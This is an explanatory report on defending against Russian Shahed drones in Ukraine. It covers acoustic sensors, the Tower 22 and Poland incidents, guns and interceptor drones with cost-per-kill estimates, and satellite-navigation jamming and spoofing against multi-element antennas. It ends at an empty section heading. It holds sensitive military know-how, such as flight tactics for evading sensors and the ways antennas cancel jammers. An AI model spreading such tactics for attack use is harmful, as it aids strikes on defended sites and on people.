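Wind and traffic noise can drown out a drone, and distance changes its sound. According to AlgorithmWatch's *From cloning actors' voices to detecting missiles*, Zvook's developers found that a missile recorded far away sounded completely different from the same missile close up, so they asked the military to help them record missiles at close range.

A drone can avoid microphones on the ground by flying high. FENEK, a Ukrainian system with several microphones at each station, can detect a Shahed from 3 kilometers away, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine's FENEK acoustic system now detects cruise missiles*. If the Shahed flies at a height of 2 kilometers, a station can detect it only within 2.2 kilometers along the ground, which shrinks the area the station covers by 44 percent. According to Janes, Russia moved its Shaheds above 2,000 meters because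 of Ukraine's microphones and guns. But radar can detect them from much farther away at that height than when they fly low, so a Shahed cannot avoid both microphones and radar at once.

Fast drones are a harder problem. Sound takes about nine seconds to travel 3 kilometers. In that time a Shahed flying at 180 km/h covers 440 meters, which leaves a crew at the microphone about 50 seconds before it arrives. A jet-powered drone at 600 km/h covers 1.5 kilometers and leaves them about nine seconds. Stations farther out can give earlier warning, but the drone's reported position always lags behind its real one.

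Russia may also have found a way to make low-flying drones quieter. In November 2026 Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian communications specialist, said jet-powered Shaheds were shutting off their engines just before impact and coasting the last stretch, according to 24 Kanal's *Flight in silence* (2026). They were also increasingly approaching at extremely low altitude. The Institute for the Study of War thought this might get them past some acoustic sensors, according to Vivdych's *Silent final approach may let Russian jet drones slip past* (2026). Stations farther out would still pick up the engine, so the network would lose the drones mainly near their targets.

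Microphones are one of the few ways to detect a fiber-optic drone near the front. Zvook makes a small sensor for this, with a claimed range of 150 to 450 meters, according to UAS Vision's *Ukraine Develops Acoustic Detector for FPV Drones*. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers that distance in 5 to 16 seconds, which leaves time to take cover but not much else. The company recommends placing the sensors 400 to 600 meters apart, so a single line along 1,000 kilometers of front would need about 2,000 of them.

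### The networks spread in 2026

Russia is building an acoustic network, which is some of the better evidence for such networks. Zhang reports that a Russian research center announced in September 2026 that it would mass-produce a network called Spider, whose sensors identify a drone by its sound and estimate its direction and speed. Russia has spent years flying drones over Ukraine's microphones, so it probably has a good idea of how well they work.

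Lithuania began installing a trial version of Sky Fortress in October 2026 to establish how well it detects and identifies drones there. This version also picks up radio signals, so it can detect some drones that are too quiet or too far away for a microphone. The trial started late, partly because engineers had to adapt the system to Lithuania's American-made equipment, according to Militarnyi's *Lithuania Deploys Ukrainian SkyFortress Acoustic Drone Detection System* (2026). In September, Italian fighters had shot down a drone that entered Lithuania from Belarus, the first shot down over the country, according to Daily Baltic's *Lithuania tests Ukrainian SkyFortress drone detection system* (2026).

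### Tower 22: a drone on the radar screen

On January 28, 2024, an Iranian-backed militia's drone killed three American soldiers and wounded more than 70 people at Tower 22, a small US base in Jordan. Officials said the next day that the crew had mistaken the drone for an American one returning to base (The New York Times, *Mix-Up preceded deadly drone strike in Jordan, U.S. officials say*). An early military assessment suggested instead that the drone had flown too low for the radar to detect (The Spokesman-Review).

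The Army's later investigation found that the radar had detected an unknown object about four minutes before the explosion, according to a Washington Post account carried by Stars and Stripes (2025). The Army withheld more than half of the investigation report. The night crew was watching an American drone land, and the base's powerful surveillance camera was pointed at it too. Crew members told investigators that they had seen two objects, which they took for birds or thought too distant to matter. The radars could not distinguish drones from other objects.

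If the drone flew at a Shahed's speed, it was about 12 kilometers away when it appeared on radar. Terrain, a weak echo or the radar's settings might explain such a late detection. The curve of the Earth would not, because the horizon for a radar 10 meters up is 13 kilometers away even for an object at ground level.

Tower 22 had jammers but nothing that could shoot a drone down. Four months before the attack, the Army's regional command had denied requests for such a weapon and for a better radar. Four minutes was still enough time to send people to the bunkers, but nobody gave the order, even though the crew had received an intelligence warning about 90 minutes before the strike. Investigators blamed poor training, exhaustion and confusion about who was in charge. The Army then cut the night shift from 12 hours to eight and assigned more leaders to the base.

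### Poland: which drones to shoot

On the night of September 9–10, 2025, Russian drones entered Poland during a large attack on Ukraine. Poland's defense minister first said that radars had tracked between 11 and 20 objects (European Pravda, *Polish defence minister estimates number of drones entered Poland*, 2025). Prime Minister Donald Tusk later put the number at 21, most of them from Belarus. Polish and Dutch aircraft shot down at least three (Liang, *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland*, 2025).

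The authorities found fragments at 16 locations, some far inside the country. An expert quoted by Newsday thought this might mean that detection had been lacking somewhere. The wide range in the first count also suggests that the radar picture was unclear. But a low number of shootdowns alone does not show that the radars missed the other drones. Poland's Operational Command said it was tracking several objects on radar and had decided to shoot at those that could pose a threat, according to MILMAG.

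That decision depended on knowing which drones were dangerous. In November Lieutenant General Maciej Klisz said investigators had found explosives on several of the drones, according to UNITED24 Media's *Absolutely Real Threat*. The aircraft had shot down only a few of the drones, so Poland may have tracked armed ones and let them fly on.

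## Guns and interceptor drones against Shaheds

The first Patriot air defense system that Ukraine lost faced 75 Shaheds arriving one after another. The defenders shot down 73 of them, but the attack still damaged the Patriot, according to *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine's Air Defences*, a 2025 commentary by Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute. A Patriot missile costs over $3 million, about 85 times as much as a $35,000 Shahed, so Ukraine could not solve the problem by firing more missiles. It turned first to machine guns on trucks, and later to interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each.

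### Mobile fire groups

Kyiv Independent's *How Russia's Shahed drones are getting more deadly* (2025) describes a mobile fire group that had guarded the northwest of Kyiv for two years. Its commander, Oleksiy, fires a Browning heavy machine gun from the back of a truck while a crewmate searches the sky with a spotlight. Thermal sights let the crew see drones they cannot find with the spotlight. Their tablet shows the tracks of incoming targets and live video from other groups' sights. Some groups also carry shoulder-fired Igla or Stinger missiles, which reach higher than the gun but are in shorter supply.

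When a Shahed flies low, Oleksiy's crew has five or six seconds to find it, aim and destroy it. The drone covers 250 to 300 meters in that time. A Browning fires roughly eight to ten rounds a second, so the crew can fire about 50 rounds at most. In a scene from Pulitzer Center's *Killzone Donbas* (2025), one gunner had fired about 50 rounds by the time a smoking drone glided into a field. His crew did not yet know whether they had hit a Shahed or a Gerbera.

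At a few dollars a round, such a burst costs far less than a missile or an interceptor drone. The main expense is the people, and Watling writes that the groups absorbed about 50,000 of them. Even if they had shot down all 4,198 drones Russia launched in March 2025, that would have been one drone for every 12 people. Oleksiy's crew shot down six that month, so many other crews must have shot down none. Because the guns have such a short range, crews have to be in position before a drone arrives, and many end up stationed where none comes.

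For a while the groups were a large part of the defense. On one night earlier in the war, they shot down 28 of the 55 Shaheds destroyed in northern Ukraine, according to Militarnyi's *40% of Shahed Drones Destroyed by Mobile Air Defense Teams*. Russia then began flying its Shaheds above 2 kilometers, beyond the reach of Oleksiy's Browning, which is about 1,800 meters. Crews along the route could no longer hit them, so only those near the target could shoot.

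Oleksiy said that some Shaheds maneuvered when his crew switched on the spotlight, and that remote operators filmed the crew's position so that later drones could avoid it. By April 2026, Russian operators were also attacking the groups, steering Shaheds into them while the crews fired at another drone, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is now using one Shahed to distract* (2026).

Mobile groups made at most about 38 percent of Ukraine's Shahed kills in June 2026, according to a rough calculation from commander in chief Syrskyi's figures. Ukraine destroyed nearly 5,000 Shahed-type drones that month, according to *Syrskyi shares successes against Shaheds in June* (Zhorov, 2026). The "first echelon of interception," one of several belts of interceptor drone crews, made 55 percent of the kills. Army aircraft destroyed 338 targets and automated gun turrets 26. The remaining 38 percent or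 so also includes kills by missiles and the other interceptor belts.

Justin Bronk, also of RUSI, nevertheless called the mobile teams "increasingly successful" that summer in Breaking Defense's *How Ukraine tries to intercept Russian drones more effectively — and affordably* (2026). The crews he described had a range of cheap short-range weapons, so this does not mean that machine guns had recovered their old share.

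Training makes a large difference too. Taras Chmut, who heads the Ukrainian military charity Come Back Alive, described weapons tests in which a factory crew hit the target easily and a newly mobilized crew failed with the same equipment on the same day. Many soldiers get only two weeks of training, according to Euromaidan Press' *There are no good hands anymore* (2026). Chmut also said that ground crews sometimes have to let Shaheds pass because Ukrainian fighter jets are chasing cruise missiles overhead.

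### Automatic cannon and guns on aircraft

A larger gun can reach some of the high-flying Shaheds. The German Gepard is an armored vehicle with two radar-assisted 35-millimeter cannon. It can hit drones at altitudes up to 4 kilometers, and its ammunition costs about $1,000 a round, according to UNITED24 Media's *Why Russia's drone swarms are getting deadlier by flying higher*.

Skynex, a newer German system, fires programmable shells of the same caliber. Each shell bursts just in front of the drone and releases 152 tungsten projectiles, so it does not need a direct hit. The Ukrainian broadcaster Espreso reports that a Skynex typically fires about ten rounds at a Shahed, though in a video from August 2025 the first round was enough.

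If Skynex shells cost as much as the Gepard's, a ten-round burst costs $10,000. Against a $35,000 Shahed, that is a cost-exchange ratio of about 0.3, and a second burst would still leave it below 0.6. But a gun that reaches 4 kilometers in every direction covers only about 50 square kilometers, so Ukraine would need some 10,000 of them to cover the territory it controls. It has scores of Gepards and far fewer Skynexes, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just solved the hardest math problem in modern air defense*. The guns therefore make sense around a power station or a city, but not along a Shahed's whole route.

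Ukraine also uses guns on helicopters, propeller planes and fighters, which can climb to the Shaheds and follow them. Helicopters destroyed more than 440 drones in May 2026, and Bronk credits Ukraine's Western fighters with shooting down well over 2,500 Shaheds and Gerberas since 2025. F-16 pilots use cannon and cheap guided rockets to save missiles. They have to fly fast and close to a small, slow target, and fragments from its warhead can hit their aircraft. Bronk worries more that these sorties wear out the fighters, which Ukraine needs to shoot down cruise missiles.

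### How an interceptor drone catches a Shahed

Radar or microphones first pick up a Shahed, and its track appears on the interceptor crew's screen. The crew launches the interceptor, which climbs toward the point where it should meet the Shahed. A good radar shows both aircraft, so the crew can steer the interceptor toward its target. Once the Shahed appears in the interceptor's camera, the pilot closes in and either rams it or sets off a small charge beside it. A commander in the National Guard's Lazar's Group, call sign Phoenix, said in C4ISRNET's *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026) that his pilots still did most of this by hand because the AI features sometimes did not work.

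An interceptor that climbs 20 meters a second would need two and a half minutes to reach an altitude of 3 kilometers, and a Shahed flies 7.5 kilometers in that time. Ukrainian crews first used ordinary FPV drones as interceptors, which worked against reconnaissance drones but climbed too slowly to be reliable against Shaheds.

If the Shahed has already passed, the interceptor has to chase it. The distance it must fly is

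distance = gap × v / (v − u)

where v is the interceptor's speed, u is the Shahed's, and the gap is the distance between them when the chase begins. With an interceptor at 300 km/h and a Shahed at 180 km/h, the distance is 2.5 times the gap. A 10-kilometer gap therefore takes 25 kilometers and five minutes to close, and 25 kilometers is about as far out as the common Sting interceptor operates.

Meeting the Shahed head-on saves time and battery, because the same 10-kilometer gap closes in 75 seconds. But the two aircraft approach each other at 480 km/h, so a pilot who first sees the Shahed 500 meters away has less than four seconds to line up, compared with 15 seconds when approaching from behind. The best position is slightly ahead of the Shahed and near its path, which again requires an accurate track.

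### The main types

Anna Hvozdiar, a Ukrainian official, named the Sting, Merops, P1-Sun and Blyskavka among the country's five most effective interceptors, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones intercept more than 3,000 Shahed-type drones* (2026). The fifth is a joint project with the United Kingdom, presumably the Octopus that Watling mentions. The table draws on these sources and on DroneXL's *Ukraine is scaling up interceptor drones* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Economist.

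| Interceptor | Speed and ceiling | Price | Guidance before impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sting (Ukraine) | over 300 km/h; several thousand feet | $2,000–2,500 | Pilot |
| P1-Sun (Ukraine) | about 350 km/h | Ukrainian average is up to $3,000 | Pilot |
| Merops (United States) | attacks from below | much more than a Sting | Autonomous once the target is in view |
| Octopus (UK and Ukraine) | can reach high-flying Shaheds | competitive with a Shahed's | Image recognition |

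Watling notes that Shaheds can fly above some interceptors. The Sting's ceiling of "several thousand feet" is perhaps 1 to 3 kilometers, so a Shahed at 4 kilometers might be out of its reach. Watling also thinks image recognition makes the Octopus significantly more likely to hit.

The Merops has the highest reported success rate, 95 percent, but the Sting was the leading interceptor in early 2026, partly because of price and partly because Russia had adapted to the Merops. Russia learned that the Merops attacked from below, so it flew Shaheds lower and had them make random turns that confused the Merops' software.

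### From trials to mass use

Ukraine showed in the summer of 2024 that drones could hunt reconnaissance drones, and tested the Octopus that year. Factories were ready to make the Octopus in February 2025, but a dispute over intellectual property inside the Ukrainian government delayed production until autumn. Russia launched its heaviest raids of 2025 during the delay. The Sting nearly disappeared early that year when its maker, Wild Hornets, ran short of money.

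Production then grew quickly. Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council said the country made 100,000 interceptors in 2025. The government reported another 40,000 in January 2026 alone, and President Zelensky said factories could make 2,000 a day with enough funding, according to Kossov. The Defense Ministry said units received over 1,500 a day that winter.

The table shows how much crews used interceptor drones. The February figures are Syrskyi's, from Ukrinform's *Interceptor drones shot down over 70% of Shahed drones over Kyiv*. The March kills are also his count, from Ukrainian News' *Interceptor drones destroy 55% more targets in March*, and the March sorties are calculated from the February number and the nearly 55 percent rise since then. The May kills are from Shpodareva (2026), *Syrskyi: Interceptor drones shoot down most Shaheds*.

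| Month in 2026 | Sorties | Drones destroyed | Kills per sortie | Share of all drones stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | about 6,300 | over 1,500 | 24% | about a third |
| March | about 9,800 | over 2,300 | 24% | 39% |
| May | no figure | over 3,500 | no figure | 47–51% |

Syrskyi counted 3,500 kills in May alone, as Struck-Feshchenko (2026) also reports in *Russia to Double Jet Drone Strikes to 50%*. *A war of drones* mistakenly presents the figure as a running total "by May."

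The February share comes from the Air Force. The March share is the number of kills Syrskyi reported divided by the 5,833 drones that the Defense Ministry counted as intercepted in *Ukraine air defence intercepted over 90% of drones in March* (2026). The May figure is a range because Welsch and Oko Hora give different totals. The count of all drones stopped includes jammed ones, so interceptors probably made up a higher share of the drones shot down. Syrskyi said that interceptors were now responsible for most kills.

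Other figures seem to conflict because their sources counted different things. The Economist reported that interceptors made 70 percent of Shahed kills in January, twice the Air Force's figure for all aerial targets a month later. But its total was only 1,704 Shaheds, so it must have left out most decoys and jammed drones. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian interceptor drones destroy over 33,000 enemy UAVs in March* (2026) reports that Defense Minister Mykhailo Fedorov credited interceptors with more than 33,000 kills that month, 14 times Syrskyi's number. Fedorov included small reconnaissance and attack drones at the front, which far outnumber Shaheds.

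Manufacturers' totals are harder to reconcile. DroneXL reported that the P1-Sun interceptor had destroyed just over 700 Shahed-type drones by late February, while Ukrainska Pravda reported that it had destroyed more than 3,000 between the start of the year and late April. For both figures to be right, the P1-Sun would have had to destroy about 2,300 drones in two months, as many as Syrskyi credited to all interceptors in March.

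Video makes these claims harder to fabricate, though Ukraine's government collects and judges the footage itself. The Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine's Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026) says crews upload footage of every hit and Brave1, a government defense technology agency, verifies it. By October 22, 2026, this system had recorded more than 35,000 hits by all weapons on Shahed-type drones, or about 3,600 a month.

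### How often an interceptor succeeds

Published success rates for interceptor drones range from 24 to 95 percent. The lowest is the number of kills Syrskyi reported divided by the number of sorties, and was the same in February and March. Zelensky gave an average of 68 percent, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's interceptor drones now account for 30% of air defense kills*. Wild Hornets reports 80 to 90 percent for the Sting, depending on the operator's experience, according to DroneXL's *Ukraine's 5th Assault Brigade Trades $2,000 Sting Drones For $50,000 Russian Shaheds* (2026).

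The higher rates probably leave out flights in which the pilot never found the target. A pilot who finds a Shahed on 35 percent of flights, and hits 68 percent of those that appear in the camera, has a hit rate of 24 percent per sortie. Neither Zelensky nor Wild Hornets defined their rates in these reports, so this is a guess. The rate per sortie is more useful for planning a defense because it includes the interceptors that never find a target.

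However, Fedorov's 33,000 kills do not fit a rate of 24 percent. At that rate, crews would have flown about 137,000 sorties in March. If deliveries were still 1,500 a day, units received only about 46,500 new interceptors that month. Crews would have needed to hit with 71 percent of those, or to draw on large stocks and reuse many drones that missed. Interceptors may do much better against slow reconnaissance drones near the front than against Shaheds at night, or Fedorov's count may be too high.

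The success rate also determines how many interceptors a crew needs. If attempts are independent, a crew that sends two interceptors at once, each with a 68 percent chance of success, stops the Shahed about 90 percent of the time. If each had a 24 percent chance, the crew would have to send nine to do as well. Sending them one at a time at that lower rate would use about four per kill on average, if the Shahed stays within reach long enough.

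### What a kill costs

Dividing the interceptor's price by its success rate gives the average cost of a kill, assuming every sortie uses up an interceptor.

| Price of interceptor | 24% success | 68% success | 85% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $8,300 | $2,900 | $2,400 |
| $3,000 | $12,500 | $4,400 | $3,500 |
| $5,000 | $20,800 | $7,400 | $5,900 |

Every figure in the table is below the $35,000 price of a Shahed, but shooting down a decoy can cost more than the decoy itself. At the lowest success rate, using $3,000 interceptors costs $12,500 per kill, while a Gerbera decoy costs $10,000. The ratio is far worse for the defender if Gerberas cost as little as Ukrainian intelligence thinks.

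Ukraine now appears able to afford to stop mass raids by propeller-driven drones, although the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group, argues that an attacker can almost always send more threats than the defender can afford to stop. If 30 percent of the 7,503 drones launched in May were $10,000 decoys and the rest were Shaheds, the drones cost Russia about $206 million. Stopping them all at $12,500 each would have cost $94 million and taken about 31,000 interceptors, fewer than Ukraine made in January. Pilots and radars would add to the cost, and the front needs interceptors too, but the defender has a wide margin.

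Lieutenant Colonel Pavlo Verkhovod of Ukraine's 25th Airborne Brigade said there was little point in shooting down every drone if the interceptors cost more than the drones. This rule is too strict when a drone is heading for a transformer or an apartment block.

American experience suggests that interceptor drones are not necessarily cheap. The US Army's Coyote, guided by a radar on its launch vehicle, was regularly hitting targets in tests by 2020. RUSI's *A Decade-Long Struggle to Thwart Iran's Drones Carries Warnings for the UK* reports that Coyotes shot down several drones in a 2023 attack in Syria, but one drone got through and injured allied Kurdish fighters. At $100,000 each, Coyotes would cost almost three times as much as the Shaheds they destroyed, even if they never missed.

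### What limits interceptors

Phoenix named radar as the main constraint. Without an accurate track, the pilot has to search a dark sky through a camera with a narrow view while the battery runs down. Low-flying Shaheds are especially difficult because the ground clutters the radar picture and can interrupt the links that guide the interceptor.

The supply of pilots is another limit, and a few good units account for many of the kills. The Nemesis brigade made a sixth of all Shahed kills in January 2026, according to The Economist. Ukraine has been training civilians as pilots, including a neurologist and a graphic designer. Night shifts exhaust crews, cold drains batteries, and cloud hides targets. Phoenix considered batteries and fatigue simpler to fix than radar. Russian jamming can also cut the pilot's control or video link, so Phoenix's unit builds its own radio systems.

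Russia has tried to make its drones harder to intercept. By January 2026 it had fitted some with rear-facing infrared lights to blind the interceptor's camera and armed a few with air-to-air missiles, according to Beskrestnov.

Because interceptors have a short range, Russia could fly around them if Ukraine put enough in one place to stop a whole raid. Ukraine instead spreads crews over hundreds of kilometers, so that each group shoots down some of the drones as they pass. Watling doubts that the Baltic states have enough depth to do the same.

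Guns and interceptors work better together than their separate records suggest, because each covers altitudes where the other is weak. Guns pushed Shaheds up to heights where radar could track them and interceptors could chase them. Watling writes that when Ukraine then cut back its machine-gun groups, Russia returned to flying Shaheds low, where machine guns can reach them but interceptors struggle.

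Mobile groups and interceptor drones were still catching most slow drones in November 2026, according to *Ukraine's sky has two kinds of threats now* (Zoria, 2026). Air Force spokesman Yurii Ihnat said in July that jet-powered Shaheds are too fast for either (*Russia's drone barrages slowed in June*, Euromaidan Press), although Ukraine has since been developing faster interceptors.

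## Jamming and spoofing satellite navigation in Ukraine and Russia

A jammer can send every drone within range off course without using ammunition, while an interceptor drone stops at most one Shahed. On one night in December 2024, nearly half of the drones Russia launched at Ukraine went off course. Within months, Russia was fitting its drones with better antennas, and Ukraine had to redesign its jammers. Russia also jams Ukraine's long-range drones and shuts down mobile internet across whole regions to hinder them.

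### How a drone loses its way

A long-range drone works out its position from navigation satellites and steers toward the stored coordinates of its target. If it loses the satellite signal, it falls back on inertial navigation, which estimates position from the drone's own movement. Beskrestnov explains in Militarnyi's *How Shahed Locks Onto Targets* that a jammed Shahed keeps its last heading by compass and its altitude by barometer. If the signal returns even for a moment, the drone recalculates its course.

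Without satellites, navigation error grows by about 2 kilometers for every 100 flown (Melkozerova, 2026, *Ukraine's latest defense against Russian missiles*). At that rate, a Shahed that loses the signal 5 kilometers from a refinery misses its aim point by about 100 meters and may still hit the refinery. If it loses the signal 100 kilometers away, it misses by about 2 kilometers. Jamming therefore works best over a wide area without gaps.

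Satellite signals are easy to drown out because the satellites are about 20,000 kilometers away. A jammer 20 kilometers from the drone is a thousand times closer, so if it transmits with the same power, its signal arrives a million times stronger.

A spoofed drone steers off course to correct for a false position. If the false signal places it 3 kilometers east of its true position, it flies west and comes down 3 kilometers west of its target. The turn is gradual, which is why many spoofed drones ended up in Belarus rather than back in Russia, according to Warrior Maven's *Ukraine jams, re-directs Russian drone swarm attack*.

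### Antennas that reject interference

Russia's main defense against jamming is the controlled reception pattern antenna (CRPA), which has several receiving elements. A jammer's signal reaches each element at a slightly different moment, and the electronics use these differences to cancel signals from the jammer's direction. In theory, an antenna with N elements can cancel N − 1 jammers in different directions, so 4 elements can cancel 3 jammers and 16 can cancel 15.

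Beskrestnov says a typical specification is to weaken several jammers by 50 decibels each, or a single one by 80. Fifty decibels is a factor of 100,000. That would cut the jammer's millionfold advantage to tenfold, which satellite receivers can usually tolerate.

Beskrestnov describes two ways to overcome such antennas. One is a dense network of jammers, so that a drone always has more of them in view than it can cancel. But adding elements to an antenna is easier than adding jammers across a country, and he warns that the network would eventually need one in almost every house. The other is a very powerful transmitter aimed at the drone. This is better suited to protecting a power station than a whole region, and it is less effective when many drones approach from different directions.

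### The contest over Ukraine, 2023 to 2026

Pokrova was Ukraine's first large spoofing network. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine deploys new electronic warfare systems to counter Russian airstrike tactics* (2023) described it as a nationwide system. Air Force spokesman Ihnat confirmed on February 13, 2024 that it was in use, according to Kyiv Post.

A second system, Lima, came from the Ukrainian company Cascade Systems and an electronic warfare unit called Night Watch. In August 2023 the Defense Ministry assigned the unit to protect Reni, a port on the Danube, according to Trench Art's *Ukrainians Built a Jammer That Tells Russian Drones They're In Peru*. The unit had to convince skeptics that its jammer was protecting the port. Lima's false coordinates sometimes place a receiver in Lima, Peru, an inside joke that also identifies whose jammer it is.

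By late 2024, the effect of jamming and spoofing was visible in the Ukrainian Air Force's daily reports, which count drones as "lost" if they disappear without being shot down. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine uses electronic warfare to redirect Shahed drones* cites an Institute for the Study of War figure that 22 percent of drones were lost in October. On the night of December 1–2, 50 of 110 drones were lost, or 45 percent. A Belarusian monitoring group counted 38 Russian drones entering Belarus in one night in late November, and 151 over the month.

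Russia's antennas then improved quickly. A Shahed that came down in October 2024 had an antenna with four elements. By early 2025 Ukrainians had found a Chinese-made antenna with 16 elements on another drone. UNITED24 Media's *Russia equips glide bombs with 12-channel Kometa antennas to counter Ukrainian jamming* (2025) gives the date of the find as January, while Militarnyi's *Does Russia have another manufacturer of “Kometa”?* gives it as March. Melkozerova reports that upgraded versions of Kometa, Russia's own antenna, made Ukraine's existing jammers, including Lima, ineffective. A Night Watch representative said yes when the journalist David Axe asked whether Ukraine was losing the war on the Shaheds.

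According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *May 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* (2025), Russia launched 7,974 drones between March 1 and May 12, 2025, and Ukraine reported 2,785 of them, or 35 percent, as lost. Ukraine reported none flying back to Russia or into Belarus, which suggests that spoofing was no longer turning drones around. The hit rate averaged 12.5 percent and reached 18 percent in early May.

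The antennas are probably one reason Ukraine's interception rate fell that spring, from 97 percent in February to 84 percent in April. The share of drones counted as lost is an imprecise measure of jamming because it includes decoys that ran out of fuel. The 45 percent figure also comes from a single night.

Lima's engineers took three months to develop Lima Quant, a new version designed to defeat the Kometa. The national interception rate recovered somewhat in July but was down to 81 percent by October, so the new jammer cannot have restored the defense by itself. Ukraine may have had too few Limas. Cascade had supplied just over 400 by May 2026 and estimated that a major city needs 30 to 100, so that supply would cover 4 to 13 major cities.

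The radio links that Russia added to some Shaheds also helped against spoofing, because an operator can steer by the camera even when the satellite receiver gives a false position. However, the links also give the defender something else to detect and jam. Ukrainian military intelligence found Lithuanian prepaid SIM cards, which let a drone send data over Ukraine's own mobile networks, in drones that attacked in 2025, according to Meduza's *Lithuanian SIM cards found in Russian drones that attacked Ukraine* (2026). SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from its Starlink satellite internet on February 1, 2026. Russia had been turning since late 2025 to mesh networks, in which drones relay signals to one another, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026). By October 2026 it was using them for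 precise strikes on Kyiv, according to Moroziuk's *'Very difficult to defeat'* (2026).

Most Shaheds still depended on satellite navigation, and Russia kept improving their antennas. In September 2026, Beskrestnov expected 20-element antennas to appear that month, according to *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front* (Mukhina, 2026). Russia was also fitting better inertial navigation, 24 Kanal reported. If that halved the drift, Ukraine would have to jam a drone for twice the distance to make it miss by as much.

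On September 30 Beskrestnov published photos of a 32-element antenna from a jet-powered Geran-4. The Insider's *New anti-jamming antenna on Russian Geran-4 drone resembles design by Chinese company* (2026) reports that Russian drones had previously carried no more than 16 elements. UNN's *рф оснастила "Шахеды", которыми атакует Киев, новыми 32-элементными антеннами* (2026) reports that the new antenna makes suppression twice as hard, which matches the N − 1 rule. Sixteen more Limas in each protected area would cost up to about €930,000, although Lima Quant relies on better signals as well as more units.

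| Period | What changed | Reported effect of jamming and spoofing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Ukraine was expanding its spoofing | 22% of drones lost | UNITED24 Media |
| December 1–2, 2024 | Spoofing had improved | 45% lost in one night | UNITED24 Media |
| March 1–May 12, 2025 | Russia had introduced better antennas | 35% lost | Institute for Science and International Security |
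| Mid-2025 onward | Ukraine introduced Lima Quant | Works against the new antennas, according to its developers | Melkozerova |
| September 2026 | First 32-element antenna | No figures yet | The Insider |

### How much the jammers stop

Recent figures for the whole country come from people with a stake in electronic warfare. Maksym Skoretskyi, who heads the electronic warfare department of Ukraine's Ground Forces, told Odessa Journal that electronic warfare neutralizes more than half of Russian aerial targets. That is hard to reconcile with the figures for May 2026. Half of that month's 7,503 drones is about 3,750, and Syrskyi credited interceptor drones with another 3,500. The total of about 7,250 exceeds the 6,869 drones that Ukraine reported stopping by all means, including guns, helicopters and missiles. Skoretskyi may have meant a different period or included weapons other than drones,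 or some drones may be in both counts because they went off course before an interceptor hit them.

Cascade says Limas jammed 20,500 Shaheds in the 18 months to May 2026, or about 1,140 a month. In spring 2025, Ukraine was losing track of about that many drones a month in total, and Lima's developers say it barely worked then. The claim could still be right if Lima worked much better later, when Russia was launching more drones.

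Lima's operators claim to suppress 70 to 95 percent of drones in their sector and reach up to 200 kilometers, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine manages to intercept Russian ballistic missiles with cheaper Lima EW* (2026). Even if these figures are accurate, they are a poor guide to the share of drones suppressed nationwide, because most of the country lies outside such sectors or has fewer jammers.

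Skoretskyi told Melkozerova that jammed drones and missiles still fall and hit something, and that one that lands intact does more harm than the debris of one destroyed in the air.

### Why jamming is cheap but can fail quickly

A Lima costs up to €58,000, so 400 of them cost at most about €23 million, or around €1,130 for each of Cascade's 20,500 Shaheds. If Lima diverted only a quarter as many, the cost per drone would be about €4,500, still less than the $8,300 or more that an interceptor kill costs at Syrskyi's success rate. These figures leave out crews, electricity and development, but diverting each additional drone costs the defender almost nothing.

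Jamming also avoids the saturation problem in the model of interceptors and attackers, because a jammer does not have to engage drones one by one. If it misleads 40 percent of the drones in a raid of 50, it should mislead about 40 percent in a raid of 500.

Jamming can fail against many drones at once, because an antenna that defeats the jammer on one drone defeats it on every drone that carries the antenna. Suppose Russia launches 500 drones, jamming diverts 200, and Ukraine has 300 interceptors, each with a 70 percent chance of stopping its target. On average, 90 drones get through. If new antennas make the jamming useless, which the defender may discover only during the raid, the same 300 interceptors face all 500 drones, and 290 get through.

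Russia can change an antenna without redesigning the drone. The Insider says Russia probably buys small batches of electronics online, sees which ones withstand jamming in combat, and orders those in bulk. It identified Harxon, a Chinese company, as Russia's main antenna supplier. Harxon employees told The Insider that a 32-element version was in development before one appeared on a drone. Factory markings on the new antenna suggest that Russia may already be making part of it domestically, so the sanctions on Harxon may have come too late to stop its production.

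Russia's adaptation still has gaps. Its ground-based navigation system, Chayka, transmits much stronger signals than satellites do and still reaches Ukraine, according to *This Defense Makes Drones (and GPS) Think They're in Peru* (2026) by RNTF, an American group that campaigns for backups to GPS. But RNTF infers from Lima's results that some of Russia's best weapons do not use Chayka.

### Russia as the defender

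Ukraine received GPS-guided Excalibur artillery shells from the United States in March 2022. A year later, Russian jamming was making them miss their targets, according to the Kyiv Independent's *The Invisible War*. Beskrestnov says jamming already covers some parts of Russia tightly, and he expects it to spread to the rest of the country. He concludes that Ukraine needs drones that can navigate without satellites, for instance by camera.

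Ukraine also controls some of its medium-range drones through Starlink. *Russia deploys powerful jammers to disrupt Starlink in war against Ukraine's drones* (Reuters, July 2026) reported that Russia was using powerful jammers against that link.

Russia has several rings of air defense missiles around Moscow, including short-range Pantsir systems on towers, which let their radars see low-flying drones from farther away. It also guards refineries and weapons factories. Satellite images showed a new air defense site at Alabuga, the industrial zone in Tatarstan where Russia makes Shaheds. When Ukraine attacked Alabuga on April 23, 2025, the defenders intercepted the aircraft and the factories were undamaged, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. The institute saw no drop in Shahed launches afterward.

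Other attacks got through. A drone strike on the Kupol plant in Izhevsk in 2025 killed three people and injured 35. A photograph in *Russia's internet shutdowns disrupt warnings about incoming drone attacks* (Antoniuk, 2026) shows the Moscow oil refinery on fire on June 16, 2026. In Operation Spider's Web in June 2025, Ukraine struck air bases far behind the border defenses with drones launched from trucks near the bases.

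Russia's Defense Ministry regularly announces how many drones it shot down but usually not how many Ukraine launched, so nobody can calculate an interception rate from its statements. Russian officials also often attribute fires to falling debris, which lets them report damage without admitting that a drone got through. A refinery fire doesn't prove that the claimed number of shootdowns is false, because if 100 drones head for a refinery and the defenders stop 98, the other two can still start a large fire.

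### Mobile-internet shutdowns

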